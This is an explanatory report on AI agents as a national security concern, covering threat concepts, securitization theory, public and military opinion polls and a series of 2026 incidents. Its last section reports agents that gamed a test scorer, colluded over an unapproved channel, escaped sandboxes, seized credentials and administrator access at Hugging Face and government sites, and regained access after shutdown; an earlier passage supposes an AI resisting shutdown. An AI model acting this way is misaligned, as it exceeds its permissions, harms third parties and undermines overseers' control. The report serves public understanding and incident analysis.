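# Autonomous machines as a national security threat: public fear, military assessment and government response

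## What makes a machine a national security threat?

National security is the protection of a state's territory, government and basic services against dangers serious enough to call for its armed forces, intelligence services or emergency powers. For most of the history of national security, those dangers came from people, such as foreign armies, spies and terrorists, and machines mattered as the weapons these people held or the targets they might hit. But a faulty computer program can raise a false alarm without anyone intending it, and in 2026 artificial intelligence (AI) systems entered real computer networks that nobody had told them to enter. Whether such a machine threatens a state, and in what sense, depends on several ideas that public discussion often confuses.

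### Automation, autonomy and agency

Shipping offers examples of automation, autonomy and agency. An autopilot that holds a compass heading is automation because it repeats a procedure that an engineer fixed in advance. A vessel that works out its own course around traffic and weather to a port its owner named has autonomy, since nobody specified its turns in advance. Agency also involves setting intermediate goals that nobody specified. A program given only the task of getting a cargo to a customer by Friday might book the ship, pay the harbour dues and write to the customs office. These are differences of degree, and none of them implies that the machine is conscious or has desires.

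An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that carries out a task over many steps without anyone approving each step. The model takes in text and produces text. Software called scaffolding runs any command in the model's output, such as opening a page, running a program or sending a message, and returns the result to the model, which produces the next command. This repeats until the task ends or somebody stops it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the US research organisation RAND, describes agents as AI tools "empowered to take action on their own". US agencies now call them "SI agents" because an executive order has the agencies use "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The official term therefore doesn't imply any particular level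 of ability.

An agent consists of files, which a person or another program can copy. The valuable part is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and a copy of them works just as the original does. A robot's software is as easy to copy, but building another robot also takes motors, metal, a factory and time. Soldiers who wreck a robot therefore have one fewer to deal with, while an operator who shuts down an agent still has to find out whether another copy is running elsewhere.

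Copying is limited by the size of a large model's weights and the hardware needed to run them. But an agent with access to its operator's servers could start more sessions of the same model without moving the weights. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US standards institute NIST, the signals intelligence agency NSA and the civilian cyber defence agency CISA, advises developers to watch both routes with particular care.

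### Capability, intent and opportunity

Analysts usually judge a threat by asking whether an adversary has the capability, intent and opportunity to do harm. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Risk Lexicon* (DHS, 2010) defines capability as the means to accomplish an objective, and intent as "a state of mind or desire to achieve an objective". A group with intent but no capability is an adversary but not yet a threat, which requires both. The closest official term to opportunity is vulnerability, a feature that leaves something open to exploitation. FEMA, the federal emergency agency, reproduces this definition from the lexicon.

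DHS expresses the test as a calculation. In its worked example, the chance of an attempted attack is 5 per cent, guards fail to stop an attempt 10 per cent of the time, and security equipment fails 30 per cent of the time. The probability of a successful attack is then 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0015, or about one in 670.

The first of those numbers is hard to estimate for a machine. Analysts can estimate it for a terrorist group from the group's statements, past attacks, recruits and purchases. A machine with no known motive provides little such evidence, and there is no agreed method for inferring a state of mind from a model's weights. The goal that the operator assigned is also a poor guide, because the worrying cases are those in which the agent goes beyond it. Analysts can test the agent many times and count how often it oversteps, which gives a frequency for the test conditions. But DHS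 cautions that frequencies generally cannot give a precise estimate for new or rare events.

Engineers can avoid the question by assuming that an attempt will happen. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". In the DHS example, this amounts to setting the chance of an attempt at 1, which raises the result twentyfold, to 3 per cent. Agents are also easy to copy, and a hundred independent attempts, each with a 3 per cent chance of success, would succeed at least once about 95 per cent of the time. But the attempts would probably not be independent, because copies of one model are likely to try similar things and defenders who notice one attempt will look for more.

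Assuming the worst about a machine's intent is sound when designing safeguards, but it is a much weaker way to estimate the danger to a country. It would count every capable machine as an enemy, so it would not help a government decide which ones deserve its attention.

### Threat or hazard

DHS distinguishes a threat, which somebody aims at a target, from a hazard, such as a badly maintained storage tank, which has no aim. Official usage doesn't always follow this distinction. DHS also lists cyber attacks as an "intentional hazard", and the definition of a threat that FEMA reproduces includes natural occurrences. An EU definition collected by Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, by contrast, limits hazards to accidental or natural phenomena.

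Whether an incident is called an attack, a crime or a failure matters because each label points to a different institution. If a hostile state directed the machine, the matter belongs to the armed forces and intelligence services, which can retaliate or threaten to. If a criminal used it, the matter belongs to the police, who need a suspect and evidence that will hold up in court. If the machine simply failed, the engineers who run it should shut it down, find the fault and repair it. Engineers who mistake an attack for a fault may restore the system and leave the attacker's way in open, while a general who mistakes a fault for an attack may retaliate against a country that did nothing. Deterrence also cannot prevent a fault such as a leaking tank, because a deterrent, as DHS defines it, works by instilling "fear, doubt, or anxiety".

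AI agents fit this scheme badly. DHS calls a risk adaptive when people cause it on purpose and can change their behaviour in response to defences. It treats natural and technological hazards, such as floods, as non-adaptive. An AI agent may try another route when one is blocked, even though no person may be directing it. It therefore has the origin of a hazard and some of the behaviour of a threat. Engineers facing such an agent would probably need help from people used to dealing with opponents, such as military or police network defenders. Deterrence could still apply only to the people who built or run the agent.

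### Enemy tool, malfunction or uninstructed action

The same loss can result from an enemy's attack, a malfunction or an action that nobody instructed a machine to take. Suppose a bank's payment system sends a million dollars to the wrong account. A foreign intelligence service may have used prompt injection, hiding in an invoice a command that the bank's AI agent then carried out. A programming error may have shifted a column, so that the system paid each supplier the sum due to the next one on the list. Or the agent, told to avoid late fees, may have come across an employee's password and used it to move money from an account outside its permissions.

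NIST, NSA and CISA define an uninstructed action as one that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take. They count prompt injection and the effects of deliberately sabotaging a model as instruction, so the hidden command in the invoice falls outside the definition, even though the bank never approved the payment. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reduces the question to whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. The agencies use the term "SI control incident" for significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. The AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas a computer or its data is the target of a cybersecurity incident, and one event can be both. An uncontrolled agent, which news reports often call "rogue AI", acts without instruction and cannot be promptly stopped by its operator, so an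 agent that oversteps but shuts down at the first command does not qualify.

The line between malfunction and uninstructed action is disputable. In the case of the shifted column, a component failed, whereas in the case of the borrowed password every component worked and the agent took a competent step towards its goal that nobody had asked for. An engineer could fairly argue that training which produces such an agent is itself defective. US guidance may treat the two together. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering guidance with one part for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

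That grouping may be adequate for making repairs, but a government that fears an attack most needs to know whether an enemy is involved. This is hard to tell from outside, because the victim sees only commands arriving over a network. The answer is most likely to be in the operator's records of what the agent was told and what it read.

### Declaring a security threat

A dangerous machine becomes a national security matter only when somebody declares it one. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account of this process, which they call securitization, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the central book of the Copenhagen School of security studies. *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (Hansen and Nissenbaum, 2009) summarises the account and applies it to computers. On this account, calling something a security issue is an act with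 consequences, like placing a bet or naming a ship (the 1998 book's examples, quoted in E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*).

The speaker, or securitizing actor, is usually someone with authority, such as a president or a defence minister. This person presents something valued, typically the nation, as facing a threat to its survival. E-International Relations calls this a securitizing move, which succeeds when the relevant audience, such as a parliament, the public or an alliance, accepts it. Officials may then act faster than usual and break rules they would otherwise have to obey. With AI, a government could conceivably seize a data centre, classify research or cut off networks without a vote.

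Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde thought it better in the long run to return issues to ordinary public debate, which they call desecuritization. One reason for caution is the security dilemma. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes how a state takes precautions, other states cannot tell whether these are defensive and respond in kind, and everyone ends up less safe.

The theory has gaps. The 1998 book defines the audience only as those whom the speaker tries to convince, which leaves open whose agreement counts. Stritzel (2007) judges that the school's work is not yet a consolidated position. The theory also explains how a claim of danger wins acceptance, but not whether the claim is true. A government can declare an imaginary danger or fail to declare a real one, so the theory complements the analyst's test of capability and intent but cannot replace it.

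In 1998 the Copenhagen School saw no need to treat computer security as a separate field because it had no cascading effects on other security issues. Hansen and Nissenbaum disagreed, and identified three features that make computers especially open to claims of a security threat. First, because networks link banks, power, transport and armies, a speaker can describe one failure spreading to all of them at once, which Hansen and Nissenbaum call hypersecuritization. No disaster on that scale had happened, so the warnings were open to charges of exaggeration but also hard to refute. Nuclear strategists, by contrast, could refer to Hiroshima. The second feature is everyday experience, since people who have dealt with a virus or a stolen card number find warnings of a larger disaster easier to believe. The third is technification, which means treating an issue as a matter for technical experts,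 whose judgements the public can hardly check and whose advice appears politically neutral.

Their article also cites a precedent for treating a machine that acts without instructions as a threat. Work from the mid-1990s distinguished deliberate attackers from systemic threats, which are dangers that arise from the unpredictability of computer systems themselves.

Hansen and Nissenbaum tested their ideas on Estonia. In April and May 2007, floods of junk traffic brought down the websites of its president, its parliament, news media and the two largest banks. The defence minister spoke of a national security situation, another official spoke of "a kind of terrorism", and the *New York Times* wrote of the first real war in cyberspace. NATO sent experts and later backed a cyber defence centre in Tallinn, but Estonia could not persuade its allies to treat the event as an armed attack under the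 alliance's mutual defence clause. It had no accepted evidence tying the attacks to the Russian state, and the attackers had not got into the systems that run power or traffic. Estonia is only one case, and Hansen and Nissenbaum concede that most of their other material is American. The case suggests that an audience may accept part of a security claim and refuse the rest, and that doubt about who was responsible strongly affects its response.

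Claims of this kind about AI reached the US Senate before the incidents of 2026. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, testified for RAND about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide variety of mental tasks. The five problems are:

- a sudden "wonder weapon" that gives one country a decisive lead
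- a shift in the balance of power towards states that adopt the technology well
- nonexperts who learn from AI how to make dangerous weapons
- artificial entities with enough autonomy and agency to count as independent actors
- instability, as states race for the technology and misjudge one another

Only the artificial entities present a danger with no human adversary. Mitre describes a program that escapes its confinement, acts across networks in ways its designers did not intend and, in the extreme, resists being switched off because that would stop it from reaching its objective. This partly answers the puzzle about intent, since the program could cause harm by pursuing a goal against an obstacle, without any hostility. However, Mitre presents this as a scenario and describes all five problems as possibilities. Its request was also modest. In a recorded version of the testimony, it asked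 the government to follow the technology closely, experiment with it and plan for contingencies that include a loss of control. These measures do not require suspending normal rules, so they count as ordinary politics in the Copenhagen School's terms.

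## What do the public and the armed forces fear from machines?

A president who declares that machines threaten the country needs the public to agree. Most Americans are already uneasy about AI, but for different reasons. Some fear losing their jobs, some fear foreign hackers, and some fear machines that nobody can control. Pollsters often combine these fears in one question, so a high figure can seem to support emergency measures against a danger that few respondents had in mind.

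### Enemies, jobs and uncontrolled machines

Americans seem to worry more about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,051 US adults on 16–18 September 2026, after AI companies had disclosed that summer's incidents. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but even more worried that people would use the models to harm others (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). A year earlier, Gallup found that 87 per cent of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within two decades, and 43 per cent thought it very likely (Vigers and Lall, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*). Twenty years is a long time, though, and "attack" could mean anything from a propaganda campaign to a strike on the power grid.

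Job loss is about as common a fear. In a Quinnipiac University (2026) poll published on 30 March, 70 per cent of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Only 30 per cent of employed respondents feared that AI would make their own job obsolete, though that was up from 21 per cent a year earlier, as TechSpot reported.

One person can hold several of these fears. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), gave job loss as his main concern. He then brought up *The Terminator*, a film in which, he said, "the robots came back and killed everybody". The article, published on 8 October, reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many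 said this of protecting workers, and slightly fewer than half said it of competing with China. These answers express goals, and people can want AI kept under control without expecting it to escape.

A poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos in October 2026 separated the risks more carefully. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73 per cent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 per cent that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62 per cent that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it. But respondents to the hacking question may have pictured either a criminal using an AI tool or an AI agent breaking in without instruction.

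It would be useful to know whether the incidents disclosed from July 2026 made people more afraid of uncontrolled machines. Android Central reported the wording of a Yahoo/YouGov poll from 2025, and the US magazine The Argument (2026) polled voters shortly before the disclosures. Together with the October poll, they allow only a rough comparison:

| Date of poll | Source | Respondents | Outcome and answer counted | Share |
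|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Android Central | Americans | Humans can no longer control AI: somewhat or very likely | 63% |
| 2025 | Android Central | Americans | AI destroys humanity: somewhat or very likely | 53% |
| 29 May–3 June 2026 | The Argument | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity goes extinct because of AI: likely | 27% |
| October 2026 | The Pulse of NH | Americans | Human extinction due to the growth of AI: high risk | 33% |

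The incidents might have caused the rise from 27 to 33 per cent. The change of wording is an equally possible cause, since someone can see a high risk of an outcome without thinking it likely. The earlier fall from 53 to 27 per cent is another reason to read such figures cautiously. AI improved quickly between those two polls, so the different questions are a more plausible explanation than a halving of public fear.

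Some respondents also gave answers that are hard to reconcile. In the 2025 poll, 61 per cent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, while 63 per cent thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. If everyone answered both questions, at least 24 per cent called both outcomes likely. A person can consistently give two competing outcomes a fair chance, but the overlap suggests that many people reacted to each statement separately and had no settled forecast.

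People do not necessarily act on these fears. Only 6 per cent of the voters in The Argument's poll listed AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high. The magazine's Lakshya Jain argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,002 registered voters in which 79 per cent said they controlled technology and 20 per cent said it controlled them. The figures were the same nearly 30 years ago.

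A poll cannot show how likely a machine attack is, because respondents have no special knowledge of it. Polls are also weak evidence of what people would accept in an emergency. Someone who tells an interviewer that AI is dangerous has not agreed to let the government shut down data centres or cut off networks, and would probably want to know first what had happened and how long the measures would last. The September respondents wanted companies and the government to share responsibility for managing AI, and very few wanted to stop it completely.

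### How context changes opinion

Opinion on autonomous weapons depends heavily on the situation that the pollster describes, as the political scientist Michael Horowitz showed in a 2016 study. According to Lushenko's summary of the study in *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), support for fully autonomous weapons can rise when people consider international competition, and it also rises when the weapons protect soldiers.

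The Gallup survey showed a similar shift nine years later. When asked whether the United States should develop autonomous weapons that use AI, 39 per cent of respondents were in favour and 48 per cent against. When the question supposed that other countries had developed such weapons first, 53 per cent were in favour and 32 per cent against. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) noted that US defence officials describe competition with China in much the same way. A campaigner for a ban and a defence minister could each accurately cite the survey in support of their position, since many people oppose these weapons in general but would want them if a rival had them.

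Answers also change when a poll offers a middle option. In a poll of 1,976 US adults on 25 February 2026, published by the Washington think tank ITIF (2026), 49 per cent supported research on AI-controlled weapons but not their deployment, while only 21 per cent favoured deployment. Some people counted as supporters in yes-or-no polls may therefore want the weapons researched but not deployed.

Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, described in Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* Chinese respondents were more supportive overall, but information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected opinion in similar ways in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. This is compatible with Horowitz's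 result, because a rival's possession of a weapon is a reason to build one, whereas the enemy's identity has little bearing on whether the weapon will work.

Outside the United States, too, people object most to machines that kill without human approval. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) analysed a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including Britain, Germany, Taiwan and China. Respondents judged six military uses of AI that differed in whether they involved lethal force and how much a human decided. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Support for military AI as a whole was most strongly associated with a belief that AI is beneficial, followed by a readiness to use military force.

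Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what they had expected. The researchers suggest that some respondents regard military AI as a strategic necessity. A survey of this kind cannot establish the cause, but governments should be careful about what they infer from public fear, because people who are frightened of AI may want their army to have more of it.

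These fears may come from films such as *The Terminator* and *WarGames*, which showed audiences dangerous military computers in the 1980s. *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), a survey experiment with Americans by Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, found that people who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The link was stronger among heavy viewers who were first reminded of popular culture. This is some evidence that fiction shapes opinion, but people who already distrust machines may also choose to watch such films. Fiction also can't explain the whole pattern, because the same films were available to the Gallup respondents who changed their minds when a rival built the weapons first.

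### What officers and officials fear

American officers are wary of autonomous systems for more practical reasons. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers there and at the Naval War College, two schools from which the armed forces draw future generals and admirals. In his conjoint experiment, each officer read nine descriptions of an AI system in a large war and rated their trust in it. The descriptions randomly varied nine features, including the system's purpose, precision, autonomy, civilian casualties and legal oversight, to isolate the effect of each.

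Civilian deaths had the largest effect on officers' trust. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust fell to 0.47 in the scenarios with the most deaths. It was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person. Higher precision raised average trust from 0.59 to 0.70. Officers also trusted a system more when international rules governed it, and about equally when US rules did. Unlike the public in the Gallup survey, they were not swayed by which other countries had the technology.

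The sample was small, with nearly one hundred usable responses according to the Modern War Institute at West Point, and does not represent the US military as a whole. Lushenko also presents the results as evidence about high-level decisions on war, although the officers read about a new technology that the army used in battle. He acknowledges that other scholars may dispute this step and that a questionnaire cannot reproduce the sleeplessness and anxiety of a crisis. More importantly, none of the nine features involved a system disobeying its operators. The officers were judging whether a weapon would perform well, so their answers are weak evidence of whether they expected one to escape control.

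Officers may also support a system they do not trust. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes another experiment at the two colleges that month. It varied whether AI was used for battlefield or strategic decisions, and whether a human or a machine was in charge. Trust fell most, by 18.8 per cent against a baseline group, when a machine was in charge of strategy. Of the four arrangements, officers most supported machine control on the battlefield, yet they trusted it significantly less than they supported it. Lushenko suggests that they may feel obliged to accept forms of warfare that go against their own preferences. If he is right, a general's public support for a new weapon is poor evidence that the general trusts it.

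Younger soldiers may be better judges of when to rely on a machine. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each participant identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The cadets were less likely to follow or reject an algorithm too readily. Their training may explain this, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The cadets also took the survey as coursework for bonus points, and officers in a command centre may behave differently.

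Civilian and military officials have given more direct answers about losing control. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 US practitioners, 87 per cent of whom had worked in government, for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. They answered between 30 April and 15 July 2026, mostly before the summer's incidents became public. When asked to rank the three greatest threats from AI to national security, 72 per cent included misuse by adversaries and 51 per cent included automated disinformation. Only 39 per cent included humans gradually ceding agency to AI, the option closest to a loss of control.

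Yet the same people thought a loss of control quite possible. Their median estimate was a 33 per cent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent, too wide a range to guide planning. Operating outside human control could also mean anything from one agent that an operator takes a day to stop to a permanent loss of control over many systems. Estimates of catastrophe were lower. About a quarter of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause a disaster killing more than 10 million people before 2050.

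The survey results are probably skewed towards concern. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited respondents through professional networks and personal recommendations, and they acknowledge that people interested in AI risk may be overrepresented. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the work, has called for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. But not all respondents were alarmed. One complained that leaders had "focused too much on the risk", and another that AI companies' models "fail drastically in NatSec settings today".

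They agreed most firmly that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, with 96 per cent saying so. Seventy per cent would bar AI from starting military actions that could escalate a conflict between states, and 56 per cent would ban lethal autonomy without human authorisation. Their greatest concern about military use in general was that AI would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders could handle, which could happen even if every machine did exactly what its operator intended.

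US intelligence agencies have also looked mainly at foreign adversaries. Their March 2025 Annual Threat Assessment was organised by actor, with drug cartels and terrorists first, then China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, so it did not rank AI as a separate threat. The agencies discussed AI largely as a technology that those adversaries were developing or using, and they judged that China aimed to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030.

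### Drone sightings as a test of fear

Drone sightings allow a rough test of whether public alarm matches the danger, because officials later investigated what people had reported. The sightings show how people respond to a machine when they don't know who is responsible for it, but they aren't evidence of how dangerous autonomous machines are, since the drones may all have had human pilots.

In December 2018, reports of drones closed the runway at Gatwick, London's second-busiest airport, on and off for three days. The closures disrupted about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers. Sussex Police counted 129 sightings and considered 109 credible. They concluded that at least two drones had been flying, but they never found the operator, and no verified photograph of the drones has emerged. A senior detective said during the search that there might have been no drone. His chief constable was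 certain that there had been one, but conceded that some witnesses may have seen the police's own drones. The police arrested a local couple, released them without charge and later paid them about £200,000 in compensation and legal costs.

New Jersey had many more reports and even less evidence of danger. After residents began seeing lights in the night sky in November 2024, the FBI received more than 5,000 tips, of which about 100 merited further investigation. In mid-December, the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security, the aviation regulator and the Pentagon jointly attributed the sightings to lawful drones flown by companies, hobbyists and police, and to aeroplanes, helicopters and stars mistaken for drones. They found no threat to national security or public safety. The regulator nevertheless restricted drone flights over parts of the state. In January 2025, the White House said the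 regulator had authorised many of the drones for research and other purposes.

The danger was better established at Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, by contrast, but most Americans heard about it only months later, from the press. Drones entered the base's restricted airspace over 17 nights in December 2023. The Air Force confirmed the incursions and said the number of drones varied from night to night. It saw no sign of hostile intent, but it moved some F-22 fighters to another base. Officials have not publicly identified the operators.

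Across these three cases, the number of reports was a poor guide to the danger. Thousands of people in New Jersey reported aircraft that were flying lawfully, while an intrusion that displaced fighter jets caused little public alarm at the time. Publicity probably explains part of the difference, since people who have heard about mysterious drones look up more often and are less likely to dismiss an ordinary light. The public has even less information about AI agents, because people cannot see them and learn of one only when an operator, a victim or a government discloses what it did.

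## What did AI agents do without instruction in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that the US company OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to attack it. This is the best documented uninstructed intrusion of the year, because Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside investigators all published accounts. Other incidents became public in the following months, mostly through short statements that omit much of what an investigator would want to know.

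### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each task gives the agent a target program and one flaw, and the agent proves its success by retrieving hidden data called a flag. To measure its models' full abilities, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. It ran the agents in sandboxes, closed computing environments that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another.

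Many of the tasks could not be done. Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the test's developers estimate 30 to 40 per cent of the targets are impossible to attack through the specified flaw. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the incident. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI says in its technical report that 198 of the 898 tasks it uses have never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves.

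OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in an internal service that all the sandboxes shared. Other agents found the request and replied. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on this improvised message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent with a large computing budget assigned work to hundreds of others. Some agents ruined their own runs by doing experiments whose results could help only other agents.

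About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that the public can use.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks, and submitting it would have earned a perfect score. But their reasoning, the text that a model generates before it acts, shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained it. They spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI had not set up, and that effort led to the attack on Hugging Face.

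### What the agents reached

On 10 July, one agent obtained working credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and posted them on the message board. Early the next morning, the same agent extracted data from one of the company's servers, and hundreds of others abandoned their projects to join in. By late afternoon, an agent was running its own commands there. OpenAI says the agents went from controlling a single component to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. About 700 agents took part.

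The agents ran commands on 41 components of the live system that processes datasets. They downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services, private network and staff messaging. One agent also altered a private code repository and proposed adopting the change, but the change never reached the software that customers use. Along the way, the agents took over a computing environment that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal, and stored files in someone's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name.

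The confirmed damage was small for an intrusion this deep. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the site's public models, datasets or applications. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently related to ExploitGym and a similar test. The agents also read some operational records of search queries. Hugging Face still had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace its credentials and bring in outside investigators.

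The published accounts differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked, since many of them had already identified their tasks as impossible. Their explanation is more convincing, because the agents could already produce the flags and had little need for solutions. On either account, the agents did not aim to harm Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical review, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

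The instructions told each agent to use only the specified flaw, and the agents recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical. They joined the attack anyway because it might help the group's research and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. At least one agent refused after identifying the activity as malicious in its reasoning.

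Many agents received requests from other agents to take part in the attack. Neither the operator nor an attacker sent these requests, so the attack was still uninstructed in the US agencies' sense. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks they carried this habit over to channels it had not approved.

### Detection and shutdown

OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the 11 most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an external process ended them but could not establish which one. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

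Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses AI to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. Staff then needed AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events, but safeguards on the commercial models they tried first blocked the attackers' commands because the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Staff instead used a freely available model on the company's own machines. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion and said that it had informed law enforcement. It did not know whose system it was.

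The next day, OpenAI, worried as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected its data. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that had gained administrator access inside its research systems. The staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI stopped the tests and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face did.

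Staff had seen earlier signs of trouble. Agents in training had left one another messages since May, and around 26 May an internal team observed the messages and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out the shared service. OpenAI replaced it, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing three days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

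It is debatable whether these agents were uncontrolled. OpenAI ended the tests soon after it understood the problem, so the agents kept running for most of July mainly because they went unnoticed rather than because they could not be stopped. But stopping agents did not remove what they had left behind, and on 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model used files left by earlier ones to help regain administrator access. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. It then found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July.

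### Other incidents

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations. Several AI companies besides OpenAI have reported that their models acted without permission or even hacked websites, according to the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

In June, an OpenAI agent entered a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It bypassed access controls and reached non-public files, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026), but OpenAI found no sign that it had accessed patient records. OpenAI did not inform the Australian government until 10 September, at least ten weeks later, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*, a Russian-language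 article based on Associated Press reporting.

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. Agents collected public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. Agents also found keys that give software access to government data, but retrieved only public information. The Los Angeles Times says this second incident involved the Department of Education. *OpenAI спря обучението на нови модели след серия от инциденти*, a Bulgarian report that cites the German newspaper *Bild*, instead says that agents used publicly available credentials at the Census Bureau. It also says that OpenAI has notified dozens of other website owners, but this claim needs better confirmation.

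Transluce, a laboratory that evaluates AI, reported that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. OpenAI has not confirmed that the agents were its own, and the department found no effect on its website or databases. Transluce also found unwanted activity on sites of the Justice and Commerce departments and of five states, but could not trace all of it to OpenAI.

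| Incident | Date in 2026 | Agents | Confirmed damage | Time until public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | About 700, OpenAI | Private code, data and credentials taken; public content unaffected | 5 days (victim), 10 days (operator) |
| Medicare statistics portal | June | One, OpenAI | Non-public files accessed; no patient records found | About three months |
| US government websites | Summer | Several, OpenAI | None found; public SEC data reposted elsewhere | Up to about three months |

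OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach much faster than the other incidents, probably because the victim had already gone public. Long delays are common. Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI systems, has listed 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and 12 per cent named the exact model and version. The list excludes incidents that companies have not made public, so the true number could be much higher.

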